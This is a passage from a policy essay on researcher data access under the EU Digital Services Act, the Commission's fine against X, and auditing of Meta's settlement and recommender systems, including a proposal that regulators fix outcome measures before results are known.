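- *Public data*, such as posts and like counts. Researchers apply to the platform itself. They must be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidance.
- *Non-public data*, which could include what the feed recommended and to whom. Only researchers at recognised research organisations can apply, and a national regulator has to vet them first.

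The second route matters more for studying recommenders, because the list of people whose feeds a post appeared in is not public, even if the post is. The national regulators that supervise the DSA handle applications and act as intermediaries between researchers and platforms, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, decides most cases because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

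If the regulator approves an application, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request. Trade secrets may therefore be a good reason to let researchers analyse data only on a secure computer, but they are not supposed to be a reason to refuse access altogether.

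#### No approvals in the first ten months

The second route opened in late October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes an official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained any data. By mid-September regulators had still not approved any applications, according to notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

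In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe why their application for data was rejected. They wanted to study how hidden influencer marketing and paid live streams on TikTok may have helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of the seven criteria, including data security and the justification for the data and time periods requested. The regulator did not accept their proof that they worked at universities, because the documents were not in one of its official languages.

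Two of the team's three members had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers from an 18-month pilot backed by the European Research Council, had already warned of significant practical barriers. If people with this much preparation fail, a doctoral student without support from a university's lawyers and security staff has little chance, even with a good question.

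Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly defend the strictness. They now see an application as a legal procedure that a university should prepare, and they note that citizens would be disappointed if sensitive data were shared without safeguards. Strict security is reasonable because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained millions of Facebook users' data through an academic's app. But rejecting proof of employment because of its language does not protect anyone's privacy, and the regulator could have asked for a translation.

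Applicants also have to request data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which would be especially valuable because the platforms have already randomly assigned users to different versions. Platforms object that their data are too sensitive to entrust to researchers, though Weller noted that they regularly sell such data.

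Researchers also have to apply separately for access to each platform's data. To find out whether teenagers who reach Instagram's time limit move to TikTok, a researcher would need both applications to be approved.

### The decision against X

The first route, for public data, has produced a clearer result. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe how X handled applications. For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process and approved nobody. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees assessed them part-time, and X sometimes left applicants waiting more than a month for an answer while requiring them to reply within two weeks.

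X had rejected applicants for public data because they lived outside the EU or lacked an institutional affiliation, though the rules require neither. It had also directed rejected applicants to its paid service, which sold equivalent data to anyone for $5,000 a month. That offer undermines any claim that privacy was the main obstacle.

The Commission also objected to X's ban on scraping, the automatic collection of data from web pages. It decided that a platform may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data, and that they do not have to ask for permission first. X can still block a scraper that it detects, and the researcher then has to show that she is eligible. The decision should make it easier to study what people post, but it helps much less with studying how the recommender distributes those posts.

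X had 90 working days to address the breach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. By mid-April 2026 it had to submit a plan for free access, looser eligibility rules and an end to the ban on scraping. If a company does not comply with such a decision, the Commission can impose further fines for each day of delay (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In May the Commission cited its action on public data as a sign of how it would enforce access to non-public data.

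### What the Commission can see for itself

Article 40 also lets the Commission and national regulators demand data themselves, and require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. "Testing" should include the A/B tests that academics have been asking for.

Lawyers may not know how to interpret a model's predictions, so in 2023 the European Commission set up the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency within its research service. The centre's specialists inspect platforms' algorithms and run technical tests for investigations under the DSA. They also study the long-term effects of recommenders on society and develop methods for assessing them. They are the people in Europe most likely to run a commercial recommender on invented users and examine its output.

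The public sees little of this work. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), the Commission presumes that the evidence it collects under the DSA, including its requests for information, should stay secret. Details of the X decision became known in January 2026 only because Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who regard the DSA as censorship, published a partly redacted copy. Some secrecy is reasonable during an investigation, since the company has not yet had a chance to defend itself. But it also means that outsiders cannot check the evidence when TikTok calls the findings about its feed inaccurate.

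### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Meta's settlement with the American states creates a different kind of audit. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement on the day of the announcement, and her signature started a six-month period for most of the product changes. The table compares the settlement's audit terms, as Bansal and Hendrix describe them, with those of the DSA.

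| | DSA, Article 37 | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The platform | Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general, jointly |
| What the auditor checks | Duties under the DSA | The terms of the settlement |
| What the auditor may see | Relevant data and premises | Staff, systems, raw data, internal documents and messages, as far as the task requires |
| Recommendations | The platform must follow them or justify refusing | Non-binding, but a "material weakness" requires a plan to correct it |
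| Reports | Public, with confidential parts removed | Apparently confidential |

Giving the states a say in choosing the auditor is an improvement, because Meta cannot simply hire the most accommodating firm. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the committee. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers consider the auditor a key part of the agreement, and that New Mexico could not get an auditor in the court order it won against Meta earlier that month.

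Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a platform-safety non-profit, welcomed independent checks on Meta's statements. But he expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. Confidentiality may make employees more candid with the auditor, and individual teenagers' records should stay private. Meta could still publish totals, such as how many teenagers reach the two-hour limit each day and how many have a parent who raised it.

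After reading the agreement for only an hour, the law professor Matthew Lawrence saw no real disclosure of harm and no monitoring of internal data in it (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). His point about monitoring seems too strong, since the auditor may examine raw data. He has a better case on disclosure, because the auditor's task is to establish whether Meta has properly introduced the time limit and the other changes. Meta could pass every audit while its recommender kept filling the permitted two hours with posts that make some teenagers miserable.

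### Fixing the measure before the result

Under the DSA, platforms write the risk assessments that regulators then have to challenge. Companies know their own systems best, and no regulator could list every danger on two dozen services. However, a company that defines the problem can define it so that its existing measures look sufficient. Dittmer (2026), writing for Amnesty in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues that this leaves regulators "on the back foot". She wants binding design standards and a requirement that companies prove with specific evidence that they meet them.

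The problem of who pays the auditor has a fairly simple solution. The largest platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee, so it could add the cost of audits to that fee and assign the auditors itself. Platforms would still pay for the audits but could no longer choose a firm they expected to be lenient.

Even an independent auditor needs to know what counts as success, and a company should not be able to choose the measure after seeing the results. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 teenagers each see two sad videos a day and the other ten each see 100. After the platform changes its ranking, the 990 see one a day and the ten see 150. The average has fallen from 2.98 to 2.49, so the company can truthfully report a 16% improvement even though the ten teenagers the measure was meant to protect now see 50% more sad videos.

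Academic researchers guard against this by registering their outcomes before an experiment starts, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team did. A regulator could require the same of a platform. In the rabbit-hole case, the regulator might choose as its measure the number of distressing videos shown to the most exposed 1% of teenagers, and state in advance the reduction it expects within six months. The platform would withhold the change from a randomly chosen group, unless that was too dangerous, and the auditor would compare that group with the users who received the change.

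Engineers can do well on a fixed measure without solving the problem. If software decides which videos count as distressing, the recommender may learn to favour distressing videos that the software misses. To catch this, the auditor could have people label a fresh random sample of what the most exposed teenagers saw, and keep the sample from the company until the labelling is finished.
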